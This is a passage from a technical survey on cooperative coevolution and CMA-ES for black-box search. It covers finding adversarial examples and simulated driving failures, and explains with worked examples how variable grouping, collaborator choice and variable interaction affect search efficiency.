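The cycle takes six queries, plus one for the starting image. Each subpopulation then produces new parts. Suppose a mutation in group A turns (+0.1, 0) into (+0.1, −0.1). Inserting this part raises the fitness to −0.1. In group B, crossover between the two best parts can produce (+0.1, −0.1), which raises the fitness to +0.2. The context vector is now an adversarial example, and no other candidate scores higher.

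Each group has nine possible settings, so trying every setting in both groups would find this candidate in 18 queries, whereas the undivided problem has 81 candidates. This reduction depends on separability, which here means that the best setting for group A is the same whatever group B contains. The algorithm can therefore search each group separately.

### Updating the groups in turn or in parallel

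In the table, the algorithm scored group B after it had stored the improvement from group A. It could instead score both groups against the original context vector and then merge the two winners. Each winning part alone raises the fitness from −0.6 to −0.4, and the merged candidate scores −0.2, as before, because the gains add up.

Merging can do harm when the groups of variables interact. In a simulated run, for example, a car might reach a crossing after 10 seconds and a pedestrian after 8. A collision requires them to arrive together, so the fitness is the negative of the gap between their arrival times, here −2. One group sets the pedestrian's timing and the other the car's.

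| Change | Car arrives | Pedestrian arrives | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 8 s | −2 |
| Pedestrian 2.5 s later | 10 s | 10.5 s | −0.5 |
| Car 2.5 s earlier | 7.5 s | 8 s | −0.5 |
| Both | 7.5 s | 10.5 s | −3 |

Either change alone brings the scenario close to a collision, but both together move it further from a collision than it was at the start. A search that updates the groups in turn avoids this mistake. Once it has stored the pedestrian's delay, the car's earlier arrival scores −3, which is worse than any part that leaves the car's arrival time unchanged. A parallel search can avoid the mistake by scoring the merged candidate and storing it only if it scores better than both single changes, which takes one more query per cycle.

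Parallel updating saves time. Suppose there are ten groups of 20 parts, each simulation takes five minutes, and the tester has 200 machines. Scoring every part takes five minutes if the groups run in parallel, but 50 minutes if each group has to wait for the one before it.

In *Sequential versus parallel cooperative coevolutionary (1+1) EAs*, Jansen and Wiegand (2003) analysed the simplest case, in which each subpopulation has one parent and one child. They proved that sequential and parallel updating are equivalent on separable functions and showed that they can perform very differently on some nonseparable ones. In *Sequential versus Parallel Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms for Optimization*, Popovici and De Jong (2006) traced the difference, for functions of real numbers, to *best-response curves*, which give the best choice of one part for every possible choice of the other. At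 the crossing, for example, the car's best arrival time is always the same as the pedestrian's.

In practice, updating subpopulations in parallel seems to lose little performance compared with updating them in turn. *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (Luke, Sullivan and Abidi, 2011) tested both methods on eight functions of 100 variables, with one million queries per run and 100 runs per setting. Updating in turn never did significantly better, and in many cases it did worse.

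### Choosing collaborators

A part needs one collaborator from every other subpopulation, so with ten subpopulations each query uses nine collaborators. The simplest choice is the *single best*, which takes the highest-scoring part from each of the others. Scoring against a context vector works in much the same way. No part has a score at the start, so the algorithm in *Sustainable Cooperative Coevolution with a Multi-Armed Bandit* draws its first collaborators at random and replaces them with the best parts after each generation.

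Single best takes little compute, but it tests each part in only one context. At the crossing, with the pedestrian's best time fixed at 8 seconds, the search would reject a car arriving at 12 seconds even if the pedestrian's subpopulation contained a part that arrives at 12. Random collaborators could reveal that match, but a poor collaborator can make a good part look bad. *Best plus random* scores each part once with the best collaborators and at least once with random ones. Potter and De Jong tested both single best and a version that adds one random set.

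Luke and colleagues also tried a method of their own, *shuffling*. It puts each subpopulation in random order and joins the first part of each, then the second of each, and so on, so one query scores a part from every subpopulation. Ten subpopulations of 20 parts need 20 queries instead of 200, but each part shares its score with nine random collaborators. In the experiment, they used the saved queries for larger subpopulations, more generations or repeated scoring.

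Single best did well on the two easiest functions, the sum and the median of the variables. On four of the harder functions, including the standard Rastrigin and Schwefel functions, shuffling with larger subpopulations was almost always the best scheme. Rastrigin and Schwefel are separable, so fixed collaborators rank the parts correctly there. These functions are hard because they have many local optima. Shuffling therefore probably did better on them because its larger subpopulations held more variety. With 100 groups, it had 1,000 parts per group, whereas single best had ten.

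This result may not hold for searches with few queries. A driving test limited to 1,300 simulations could score subpopulations of 1,000 only once, even with shuffling. Luke and colleagues suggest studying smaller populations in future work.

The undivided genetic algorithm usually ranked in the middle, so dividing the variables was worse than not dividing them when collaborators were chosen badly. With the best scheme for each function, results generally improved as the number of groups rose from two to 50, even on functions that Luke and colleagues had rotated to make the variables interact. They had expected these functions to be difficult when there were many groups, and they have no explanation for the result.

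### Assigning credit

A part with several joint scores needs a single fitness value for selection. Suppose that two parts, p and q, have each been through three queries with different collaborators:

| Part | Joint scores | Best | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | −0.9, −0.8, +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.53 | −0.9 |
| q | −0.3, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.27 | −0.3 |

p ranks above q by best score, but below it by mean or worst score. All three rules are in use. *Designing morphologies of soft medical devices using cooperative neuro coevolution* (2025), for example, takes the mean. In a search for failures, the best score makes more sense, because p has already produced a failure and q has not. Luke and colleagues cite earlier work that found the best score most effective at overcoming known weaknesses of cooperative coevolution.

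Taking the best score is riskier when the system behaves randomly, as the CARLA simulator does, because the highest of several scores partly reflects luck. More collaborators mean more chances of a lucky run. The tester can average several runs of each complete candidate before taking the best score, as GenAttack did, but this multiplies the number of queries.

Luke and colleagues found that scoring each part more than once brought only modest gains. They compared using one joint score per part with using the better of two, and for the two-score runs they halved either the population or the number of generations to keep the total queries the same. The second score didn't help on the simple sum or on either version of Schwefel. On most of the other functions it helped when there were many groups, but rarely by much. Halving the generations was always at least as good as halving the population.

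### Archives of collaborators

Testing a part with every possible set of collaborators would assess it most completely, but ten subpopulations of 20 parts each can form about 10¹³ complete candidates. As a compromise, an *archive* keeps a few parts from each subpopulation to serve as collaborators. Sharifi and colleagues explain that in iCCEA, an algorithm Panait, Luke and Harrison introduced in 2006, a part stays in the archive only if it is *informative* and *distinct*. A part is informative if adding it changes the fitness ranking of the parts it helps to score, and distinct if its Euclidean distance from the other archive members exceeds a set threshold.

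Suppose group A has three parts, p, q and r, and group B offers three possible collaborators, u, v and w. Each part's credit is the best joint score it achieves with any of the three collaborators.

| | With u | With v | With w |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| q | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| r | 1 | 0 | 6 |

With u alone in the archive, the ranking is p, q, r. Adding v raises q from 3 to 4 but does not change the order, so v is not informative. Adding w raises r to 6 and puts it first, so w enters the archive if it differs enough from u. Without w, the search would probably discard r, even though r belongs to the best pair in the table. If several collaborators change the ranking of the same parts, iCCEA keeps the one that changes it most.

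In the abstract of a second 2006 paper, listed in George Mason University's *EC lab Publications (long)*, Panait and Luke report that iCCEA generally outperformed other cooperative algorithms on their test problems. However, according to Sharifi and colleagues, the time needed to update an archive of n members grows as n³, so doubling its size multiplies the time by about eight. They say this severely slows the algorithm, which is why simpler choices such as best plus random are common. Comparing collaborators also depends on joint scores, and each new score requires a query. In their 2011 study, Luke and colleagues doubted that complex archives are necessary because a second score had only a small benefit.

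### Counting the queries

If each of k groups has N parts, each part meets c sets of collaborators, and each complete candidate runs K times, a cycle costs

k × N × c × K queries.

*Cooperative Coevolution versus Monolithic Evolutionary Search for Semi-Supervised Tabular Classification* (2026) gives the same count for two populations of sizes N_A and N_B. Each part is paired with the best collaborator and R random ones, so the total is (N_A + N_B)(R + 1)K.

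The next table shows how many cycles fit into two budgets from earlier experiments, the 10,000 queries that Qiu and colleagues allowed per image and the 1,300 simulations in the driving test. Each candidate runs once, and each population or subpopulation has 20 members.

| Search | Queries per cycle | Cycles in 10,000 queries | Cycles in 1,300 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 20 | 500 | 65 |
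| Ten groups, shuffled | 20 | 500 | 65 |
| Ten groups, one set of collaborators | 200 | 50 | 6 |
| Ten groups, three sets of collaborators | 600 | 16 | 2 |

Two cycles give the subpopulations almost no chance to evolve. When simulations are slow, a divided search therefore needs few groups, small subpopulations or shuffling. Comparing divided and undivided searches by their number of cycles is also misleading, because a cycle can require 30 times as much computation in one as in the other.

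### What division can gain

The usual argument for dividing the input is that several small spaces may be easier to search than one large one, as Nadizar and Medvet (2023) put it. The gain depends on how quickly the number of queries grows with the number of variables. If searching m variables takes C(m) queries, then searching k separable groups of n/k variables takes k × C(n/k) queries instead of C(n).

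If C grows in proportion to m, as in Whitelam's case of equal curvature, dividing the input saves nothing. If C grows as m², dividing it into ten groups cuts the total to a tenth. If the search has to try combinations, C grows exponentially and the saving can be very large. Division should therefore help most on problems with many local optima, where following the slope is not enough.

Dividing the input also reduces the number of quantities CMA-ES has to learn. Splitting the 3,072-variable colour grid into twelve groups of 256 cuts the covariance entries from 4.7 million to about 395,000 in total. However, the smaller matrices do not capture how variables in different groups should change together.

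These gains require the groups to be separable, or nearly so. Chen and colleagues count groups as separable if the best setting of each stays the same whatever the others contain, which is a broader definition than the additive one. For example, √(x₁² + x₂²) is not a sum of separate terms, but its minimum is at x₁ = 0 for every value of x₂. If the best settings depend on each other, a divided search can stop at a candidate that no change to a single group improves.

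Division can also keep good parts that an undivided search would discard. In the first section's genetic algorithm, candidate a changed the four pixels by (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1, 0). Its first half adds 0.1 to the fitness and its second half subtracts 0.3. The algorithm scored only the whole candidate, at −0.8, and discarded both halves. A divided search scores each half separately and can keep the useful one, but a part is reusable only if it remains good with new collaborators. For example, the pedestrian's delay of 2.5 seconds was useful when the car arrived at 10 seconds but harmful when it arrived at 7.5 seconds.

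### An application to network weights

Researchers have also used cooperative coevolution to search over the weights of neural networks, which can outnumber the variables in an image. *Training Quantized Deep Neural Networks via Cooperative Coevolution* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to ResNet-20, an image classifier with 269,722 weights. Quantizing a network means storing its weights with fewer bits, in this case four, so that it can run on small devices. Peng and colleagues wanted to train the network on such devices too, where full-precision gradients may not be available.

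They quantized a trained network and moved 30 per cent of its weights to a neighbouring value. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images was then about 47 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the original. The search allowed each weight two values, the one it had before the move and a neighbouring one. The algorithm stores a probability for each value of every weight. In each generation, it draws 20 networks from these probabilities, then shifts the probabilities towards the values found in the best networks. The printed settings give 20 as both the number of networks drawn and the number counted as best. This would leave no selection, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

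Every 500 generations, the algorithm ranks the weights by how quickly their probabilities have settled. It freezes the 40 to 60 per cent that settled fastest and restarts the search on the rest, using the frozen weights as a context vector. The comparison method restarts the search on all the weights. Both methods used 150,000 evaluations.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
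| With grouping | 98.50% | 91.40% |
| Without grouping | 98.05% | 89.40% |

Peng and colleagues give one result per method and don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. The task was also easier than training a network from scratch because one of the two options was always the value from the trained network. When they disturbed 40 per cent of the weights instead of 30, the grouped search reached only 82.75 per cent test accuracy with the same number of evaluations.

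The experiment is also a weak test of division itself, because even without grouping, the algorithm draws each weight independently and so already ignores interactions between weights. Luke and colleagues point out that cooperative coevolution becomes more like this kind of algorithm as the number of groups grows. The two-point difference in test accuracy therefore mainly measures the benefit of freezing the weights that have settled and using the remaining queries on the others.

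## Why correlated variables make a division fail

When the best settings of different groups of variables depend on each other, a divided search may need many more cycles, stop before it reaches a failure, or favour the wrong parts. Writers often attribute this problem to "correlated" variables, but the word has two meanings.

Neighbouring pixels are correlated in photographic data, meaning that they usually have similar values. Variables *interact* if the effect of changing one on the fitness depends on the value of another, which is a property of the tested system and its requirement. Only interaction directly makes a division fail. In the four-pixel classifier, raising x₁ by 0.1 always adds 0.2 to the fitness, so x₁ and x₂ do not interact even if they are nearly identical in every photograph. At the crossing in the previous section, a tester can choose the two arrival times independently,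 but they interact because a collision requires them to match. Correlation is at most a clue to interaction. For example, a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels in its first layer, so these correlated pixels are more likely to interact than distant ones.

### Degrees of separability

An additively separable fitness is a sum of one term for each group. If it is smooth, its mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is zero whenever xᵢ and xⱼ belong to different groups. *Cooperative coevolutionary Modified Differential Evolution with Distance-based Selection for Large-Scale Optimization Problems* (Zhong and Munetomo, 2022) defines interaction by this derivative, but points out that interacting variables can still be separable in a weaker sense. Its example is minimising (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables between 0 and 10. The mixed derivative is 2, and raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 when x₂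 is 0 but 21 when x₂ is 10. But the best x₁ is 0 for every x₂, so a divided search finds the minimum in one cycle. If the variables could range from −10 to 10, the best x₁ would be −x₂ and the weaker condition would fail. This weaker separability therefore depends on the allowed set S as well as on the function.

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a ranking of candidates, and *A Novel Two-Phase Cooperative Co-evolution Framework for Large-Scale Global Optimization* (Qiu, Ma and Guo, 2025) defines interaction by ranking. Two groups of variables do not interact if a change to one group that raises the fitness still raises it after any change to the other, and a change that leaves the fitness equal still leaves it equal. By this definition, it makes no difference whether a two-class classifier returns a margin M or the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ), because both rank all candidates in the same order.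 This is true even when M is additive, although the probability is then not additive.

### Slow progress along a valley

The function f(x, y) = x² + y² + 2ρxy shows how interaction slows a divided search. For ρ between −1 and 1, its minimum is at (0, 0), and its mixed derivative is 2ρ. Suppose x and y are in separate groups, and the search alternates between them, always finding the exact best value for one while the other is fixed. For a fixed y, the best x is −ρy, where the derivative 2x + 2ρy is zero. The best y for that x is −ρx, which is ρ² times the previous y, so each cycle multiplies the error by ρ². With ρ = 0.9 and starting from y = 1, the search moves to x = −0.9, then y = 0.81, x = −0.729 and y = 0.656.

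The number of cycles needed to reduce the error to 1 per cent is ln 100 / (−2 ln |ρ|), rounded up.

| ρ | Error left after one cycle | Cycles to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 230 |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 2,302 |

When ρ is close to 1, the function forms a narrow valley along the line y = −x. Changing x alone soon moves the point up the side of the valley, while raising x and lowering y by the same amount moves it along the floor.

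With two subpopulations of 20 and one set of collaborators, each cycle takes 40 queries, so 230 cycles take 9,200 queries for a problem with only two variables. The driving test's budget of 1,300 simulations would allow 32 cycles, leaving 53 per cent of the error at ρ = 0.99. Real subpopulations would do worse, because they rarely find the exact best value in one cycle.

Duan, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Coevolution for Non-Separable Large-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, prove that on any smooth convex function, a divided search can settle only at a global optimum, however the tester groups the variables. The proof assumes that the search finds the best setting for each group. They applied this result to benchmark functions with overlapping groups, on which earlier experiments had ended far from the optimum after three million evaluations. When they allowed 30 million, the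 search behaved as predicted. A tester with a few thousand queries could not tell such slow progress from a permanent stall.

### A complete stall

On other functions the stall is permanent. Suppose the search starts from (0, 0) and aims to maximise min(x, y), with x and y in separate groups and both between 0 and 1. Raising either variable alone leaves the minimum at 0, so no change to a single group improves the fitness, even though raising both to 1 gives the best possible value.

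Safety rules with two conditions produce this kind of fitness. For the aircraft rule in the first section, the fitness at each moment is min(500 − h, 100 − v), where h and v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. Suppose one group of variables controls h and the other controls v.

| Horizontal separation | Vertical separation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | −100 |
| 400 | 200 | −100 |
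| 600 | 50 | −100 |
| 400 | 50 | +50 |

The algorithm in the previous section stores a part only if it scores higher than the context vector, so it would stay at the first row. A version that also accepts ties could move to the second row and from there to the violation. But accepting ties doesn't always help. If the fitness is min(x, y) − |x − y|, any change to one variable from a point where x = y makes the fitness worse, so the search can get stuck anywhere on that line. Duan and colleagues show the same behaviour in a non-smooth convex function by Warga. The points where the search stops form a continuous line, and the starting point determines which one it reaches.

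Duan and colleagues describe these resting points using the game theory concept of a *pure Nash equilibrium*. If each group is a player and all players receive the same fitness, an equilibrium is a complete candidate that no player can improve by changing only its own variables. Every global optimum is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be a global optimum. They also prove that splitting a group further preserves every existing equilibrium and may add new ones, so a finer division never reduces the number of places where an ideal divided search can get stuck. In the aircraft example, putting both separations in one group removes the stall.

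### How the better pair can lose

In the two examples above, each group always responded to one fixed candidate. Scoring parts with random collaborators can avoid some stalls, but it causes a different problem when a part's fitness is its average score. For example, suppose two groups each contain parts of type A and type B. The joint score is 10 for A with A, 6 for B with B, and 0 for a mixed pair.

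If a share p of the collaborators are of type A, then A averages 10p and B averages 6(1 − p). With equal numbers of each, A averages 5 and B averages 3, so selection favours the better pair. But B has the higher average whenever fewer than three-eighths of the collaborators are A. For example, if a quarter are A, then A averages 2.5 and B averages 4.5. Selection then makes A rarer, which lowers A's average further. Once both groups consist entirely of B, a new A scores 0 and disappears.

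This effect is called *relative overgeneralization* because selection favors parts that do fairly well with many collaborators over parts that belong to the best combination. It is most likely when the best combination needs precise settings, since a random population then contains few parts of type A.

According to Duan and colleagues, Wiegand was the first to analyse this mathematically. In his model, a part's share of its subpopulation grows or shrinks depending on how its average score compares with the others'. He proved that the shares converge to a pure Nash equilibrium and showed that this is sometimes the worse equilibrium, as with B and B here. Panait and colleagues later developed *lenient* evaluation, which ignores a part's low scores. Duan and colleagues object that these models cover only very simple divisions of small, discrete search spaces, and say that lenient methods remain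 rare in large-scale optimisation.

The example also shows how many collaborators leniency requires. If each part is evaluated with c random collaborators and keeps its best score, the expected fitness is 10(1 − (1 − p)ᶜ) for A and 6(1 − pᶜ) for B. The table gives the smallest c at which A has the higher expected fitness.

| Share of type A | Collaborators needed | Queries per cycle, two groups of 20 |
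|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 160 |
| 10% | 9 | 360 |
| 5% | 18 | 720 |
| 1% | 92 | 3,680 |

If one part in 20 is type A, the driving budget of 1,300 simulations is enough for only one cycle. Leniency is therefore practical only when queries take little compute or good parts are fairly common.

### Other remedies and the benchmark evidence

The most direct remedy is to put interacting variables in the same group. This makes that group harder to search, and the tester needs extra queries to find the interactions first. Duan and colleagues propose running an undivided search alongside several divided ones and regularly sharing the best results. The undivided search can change variables from different groups together, while the divided ones make fine adjustments. Their system used 400 processor cores. The two kinds of search also have to share the available queries.

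Some problems can't be divided without separating variables that interact, such as when x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₂ with x₃. Qiu, Ma and Guo compared divided and undivided searches on two standard benchmark functions, which they call F11 and F13. Both use the same base function, but only F13's groups share variables. Each search ran 25 times with three million evaluations. The divided searches were clearly better on F11, and the undivided ones were better on F13.

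A grouping method called DG2 failed to divide F13's variables, so the search was an ordinary CMA-ES on all of them together. It did exceptionally well, though it took far more computing time. The comparison also favours division, because Qiu, Ma and Guo did not count the evaluations that the grouping methods used.

Additive separability seems to be rare in practice. Duan and colleagues checked 43 functions from a classic optimisation test set and found only one that was a sum of terms over separate groups, and they found none among 24 problems from real applications. But they also cite Jansen and Wiegand's finding that interaction alone does not make cooperative coevolution worse, and separability alone does not make it better. Weak interaction does little harm, as in the ρ = 0.5 case. The damage depends on how strong the interactions are and which of them cross group boundaries.

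### Interaction in neural networks

Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as a change to the image switches no unit on or off, each class's raw score, or *logit*, is a linear function of the pixels. The margin between the correct class and one particular wrong class is then additively separable however the pixels are grouped, so scoring the groups separately does not harm a divided search.

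Switching a unit creates interaction. Suppose that two pixels may each change by at most 0.1, and that the fitness is

F = −0.05 + max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 0.1).

Changing either pixel alone by +0.1 leaves the unit at zero and the fitness at −0.05. Changing both switches the unit on and raises the fitness to +0.05, so the network fails. A single unit here produces the same kind of interaction as the stall in the aircraft example. If the expression inside the maximum were d₁ + d₂ + 0.2, the unit would stay on throughout and the pixels would not interact. Pixels can also interact when the highest-scoring wrong class changes, because the fitness uses the highest wrong score.

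In networks with smooth units, variables interact through curvature rather than through units switching on or off. To second order, the interaction between two changes dᵢ and dⱼ is Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the mixed second derivative. Halving the allowed change halves the linear effects but quarters the interactions, so division should do less harm when the limit on changes is stricter.

A small limit per pixel can still allow a large change overall. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 19.4, which may be far enough to switch many units. The number of pairs that could interact also grows with the square of the number of variables. How well the linear approximation holds at a given limit therefore has to be measured for each network.

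The limit on the change can itself couple the variables. An L∞ limit gives each pixel its own range, independent of the other pixels. If the margin is linear, the best change pushes each pixel to one end of its range, and a divided search can find this group by group. An L2 limit restricts the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one pixel can leave less room for the others. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are in separate groups, the fitness is 3d₁ + 4d₂, and d₁² + d₂² may not exceed 1. The best change is (0.6, 0.8), with a fitness of 5. A divided search that starts with the first group chooses d₁ = 1, which gives a fitness of 3 and forces d₂ to stay at 0. The search is then stuck, because reducing d₁ alone would lower the fitness.

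The tester can give each group a fixed share of the budget. With equal shares, the fitness here is 4.95. But if there are twelve groups and all the useful changes lie in one, equal shares allow only 29 per cent of the possible gain. A more flexible option is to scale each complete candidate back to the limit before scoring it. From (1, 0), the search over the second group could then try d₂ = 4/3, and the candidate (1, 4/3) would be scaled to (0.6, 0.8). A third option is to replace the limit with a penalty on the squared L2 size. This penalty is a sum of one term per variable, so it adds no interaction between variables, but the tester has to find a penalty weight that gives acceptably small changes.

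### Learning dependencies with CMA-ES

CMA-ES takes the opposite approach and keeps all the variables together. Luo and colleagues used it in their attacks on neural networks. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes the algorithm in detail. Each generation moves the centre m of the normal distribution to a weighted average of the better candidates, then updates the covariance matrix C, which sets the distribution's shape:

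C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁ppᵀ + c_μ(w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + … + w_μy_μy_μᵀ).

Here yᵢ is the step from the old centre to the ith best candidate, divided by the step size σ, and the weights w add up to 1. The vector p, the *evolution path*, is a running total of the centre's movements in which older movements count for progressively less. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ determine how quickly new information replaces old. A similar path controls the step size: σ increases when successive movements point in similar directions, making the path longer than random movements would, and decreases when they cancel out.

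The products yyᵀ record dependencies between variables. In the valley example, successful steps tend to raise x while lowering y. If one such step is y = (1, −1), C starts as the identity matrix, and the total learning rate is 0.2 (chosen for illustration), the off-diagonal entries of C change from 0 to −0.2 and the diagonal entries stay at 1. The next candidates are more likely to raise one variable while lowering the other. These correlations describe successful changes to the input and need not match correlations between pixels in photographs.

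Hansen explains that the ideal C for a quadratic function is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, although he says that a rigorous proof is missing. For the valley, this C gives x and y a correlation of −ρ. Sampling with this matrix works as if the valley were a round bowl, so a ρ of 0.99 is no harder than a ρ of 0. Hansen says that learning C can reduce the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude on problems with strong interactions between variables.

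The difficulty is the size of C, a symmetric matrix with n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries for n variables. Both learning rates shrink roughly as 1/n². The next table gives estimates of how many queries pass before the starting matrix's weight falls to 37 per cent. The estimates use Hansen's approximate rates and the default population size from Akimoto and Hansen (2019), *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies*, which is 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down.

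| Variables | Distinct entries | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 29 (driving test) | 435 | about 2,100 |
| 784 (MNIST image) | 307,720 | about 1.8 million |
| 3,072 (32 × 32 colour grid) | 4.7 million | about 29 million |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour image) | 11.3 billion | about 75 billion |

Learning the covariance matrix can be faster when one direction dominates, because the evolution path then grows long and speeds up the update. In that case, the number of evaluations increases only in proportion to n. Even so, a full matrix is realistic for a driving scenario but not for a whole photograph.

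Qiu, Custode and Iacca ran CMA-ES for at most 400 generations. At Hansen's learning rates, new information would make up only about 0.03 per cent of the covariance matrix by the end. If their settings were similar, learned dependencies between variables probably contributed little to the method's success, and its population and step-size control contributed more.

The matrix also takes a lot of memory and computation. Storing 11.3 billion entries takes about 45 gigabytes at four bytes each, and drawing candidates requires a decomposition whose computation grows as n³. In *The Modular CMA-ES*, de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026) report that ways of updating the distribution with less computation can match the standard one and sometimes beat it. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (2026) presents a version that stores past steps instead of C, and proves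 that it draws candidates from the same distribution. Such versions save computation, but they still need just as many queries to learn the same distribution.

### Diagonal and low-rank versions

Diagonal CMA-ES keeps only the n diagonal entries, which set a separate step size for each variable. It can use much higher learning rates, but it cannot represent dependencies. In the valley example, x and y have the same scale, so separate step sizes don't help. Akimoto and Hansen report that diagonal CMA-ES converges much more slowly than the full version when variables interact strongly and the function's curvature varies widely between directions. It still has an advantage over a divided search because it changes all variables at once. From (0, 0), for example, it can by chance increase both x and y in the same step, which raises min(x, y).

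In *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025), diagonal CMA-ES improved the objective of a 5,000-variable problem by 1.2 per cent in about 5,000 evaluations, then made no progress up to the limit of 500,000. The paper attributes this partly to the algorithm not modelling correlations between variables, but the problem's hard constraints may also have contributed. Faster learning can evidently outweigh this limitation, since *LM-CMA* (Loshchilov, 2015) notes that the diagonal version outperformed full CMA-ES on Rosenbrock's function, which is not separable, when the function had more than 100 variables.

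Akimoto and Hansen's algorithm combines both forms. It learns the diagonal quickly and the full matrix slowly, and slows its updates to the diagonal once it has learned strong dependencies. They tested it with up to 5,120 variables. It still stores the full matrix, so it does not solve the storage problem for large images.

Low-rank versions store a few directions in which many variables change together. The simplest uses the matrix I + uuᵀ, where I is the identity and u is one learned direction. Loshchilov's LM-CMA builds its distribution from stored vectors. With 40 of them, searching over a 224 × 224 colour image requires storing about six million numbers instead of 11.3 billion. Duan and colleagues point out that this kind of update suits problems with one dominant search direction better than problems with several. It also leaves out the part of the standard update that learns from the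 best candidates of each generation.

Suppose an image contains 1,000 separate pairs of pixels, and the pixels in each pair interact as in the valley with ρ = 0.99. Each pair has its own long direction, so 40 stored vectors cannot represent them all. A divided search could handle them easily by putting each pair in its own group. But if a single pattern across the whole image mattered, one stored vector could represent it, while small groups would split it. Divided searches often run CMA-ES within each group, as in the audio attack described later, so the choice of groups determines which dependencies the search can learn.

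## Choosing which variables belong together

The simplest way to choose groups is to fix them before the search starts, as early cooperative algorithms did without checking which variables interact. *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives examples with one variable per group, two halves, or k groups of equal size. Fixing the groups takes no queries, but a bad choice lasts for the whole search. For example, if the groups separate the two variables of the ρ = 0.99 valley, even an ideal search needs 230 cycles.

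### Random regrouping

Yang, Tang and Yao (2008) instead drew new groups at random in every cycle, so that interacting variables would sometimes share a group. Suppose there are ten equal groups. Wherever the first of two variables lands, the second has about a one in ten chance of joining it. The probability that they meet at least once in 50 cycles is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

The probability that five given variables all land in the same group in one cycle is about (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Over 50 cycles, the chance of this happening at least once is only about 0.5 per cent, and an even chance would take about 6,900 cycles. According to Ren and colleagues, Omidvar and colleagues showed that this probability falls sharply as more variables interact, and suggested regrouping more often by spending fewer generations on each set of groups.

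Fifty cycles also take many queries, 10,000 with 20 parts per group and one set of collaborators. The driving test's 1,300 simulations would cover six cycles, which gives two variables a 47 per cent chance of being placed in the same group at least once.

The tester must also guess a good group size. One rule keeps the same size while the fitness improves and draws a new size after a cycle without progress. Zhong and Munetomo propose a version of random grouping that doesn't require the user to set a size. Its groups are smaller, which makes each one easier to search, but interacting variables are less likely to be placed in the same group.

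Other methods choose groups using the candidates that the search has already scored. Some group variables whose values are correlated across the population, and others use mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. The attack on speech recognition in the next section uses a variance-based rule. These methods need few or no extra queries, but Chen and colleagues argue that such rules of thumb rarely find the right groups.

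### Testing two variables for interaction

*Differential grouping*, which Omidvar and colleagues published in 2014, uses queries to test for interaction directly. Ren and colleagues trace the test to an earlier criterion by Tezuka and colleagues. It follows from the definition of additive separability. If xᵢ and xⱼ belong to separate terms of the fitness, then

F = g(xᵢ, …) + h(xⱼ, …).

Raising xᵢ by δ changes only g, so the effect on F is the same for every value of xⱼ. The test measures this effect at two values of xⱼ, with all other variables fixed:

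Δ₁ = F(xᵢ + δ, xⱼ) − F(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Δ₂ = F(xᵢ + δ, xⱼ + η) − F(xᵢ, xⱼ + η)

If Δ₁ and Δ₂ differ, the variables interact. In the valley function x² + y² + 2ρxy, for example, raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 when y is 0 and 1 + 2ρ when y is 1. The difference is 2ρ, so x and y interact unless ρ is 0.

For a smooth function, Δ₂ − Δ₁ is the integral of the mixed second derivative over the rectangle that the two steps span. The test can therefore miss an interaction outside that rectangle. The two-pixel network in the previous section had the fitness −0.05 + max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 0.1). If both steps go from 0 to +0.1, raising d₁ adds nothing before d₂ is raised and 0.1 afterwards, so the test finds the interaction. If both steps go from −0.1 to 0, the unit stays off and both effects are zero, so the test misses the interaction even though it determines whether the network fails.

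Computers round their results, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ can differ slightly even when the variables are separable. The test therefore counts an interaction only if |Δ₁ − Δ₂| exceeds a threshold ε. It counts rounding errors as interactions if ε is too low and misses weak interactions if ε is too high. In the original method, the user chooses ε, although the results are very sensitive to it. A later version, DG2, sets a separate threshold for each pair of variables by estimating the possible rounding error for that pair.

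Rounding matters for neural networks because many of them compute with 32-bit numbers, which are spaced about one millionth apart near 10. If the fitness is near 10 and each pixel changes by 0.05, the interaction between two pixels contributes their mixed derivative times 0.0025. If that derivative is below about 0.001, the interaction is no larger than a few rounding errors.

### From pairs to sets

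DG2 tests every pair of variables and reuses evaluations where it can. For n variables, it needs one evaluation for the starting point, n for changing each variable alone, and n(n − 1)/2 for changing each pair together, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 + 1. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 409,966 evaluations for DG2 on functions of 905 variables, which matches this formula.

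*Recursive grouping* saves queries by testing whole sets of variables. It changes all the variables in a set at once and checks whether this alters the effect of changing x₁. If it doesn't, the method treats the whole set as separate from x₁. Otherwise it halves the set and tests each half.

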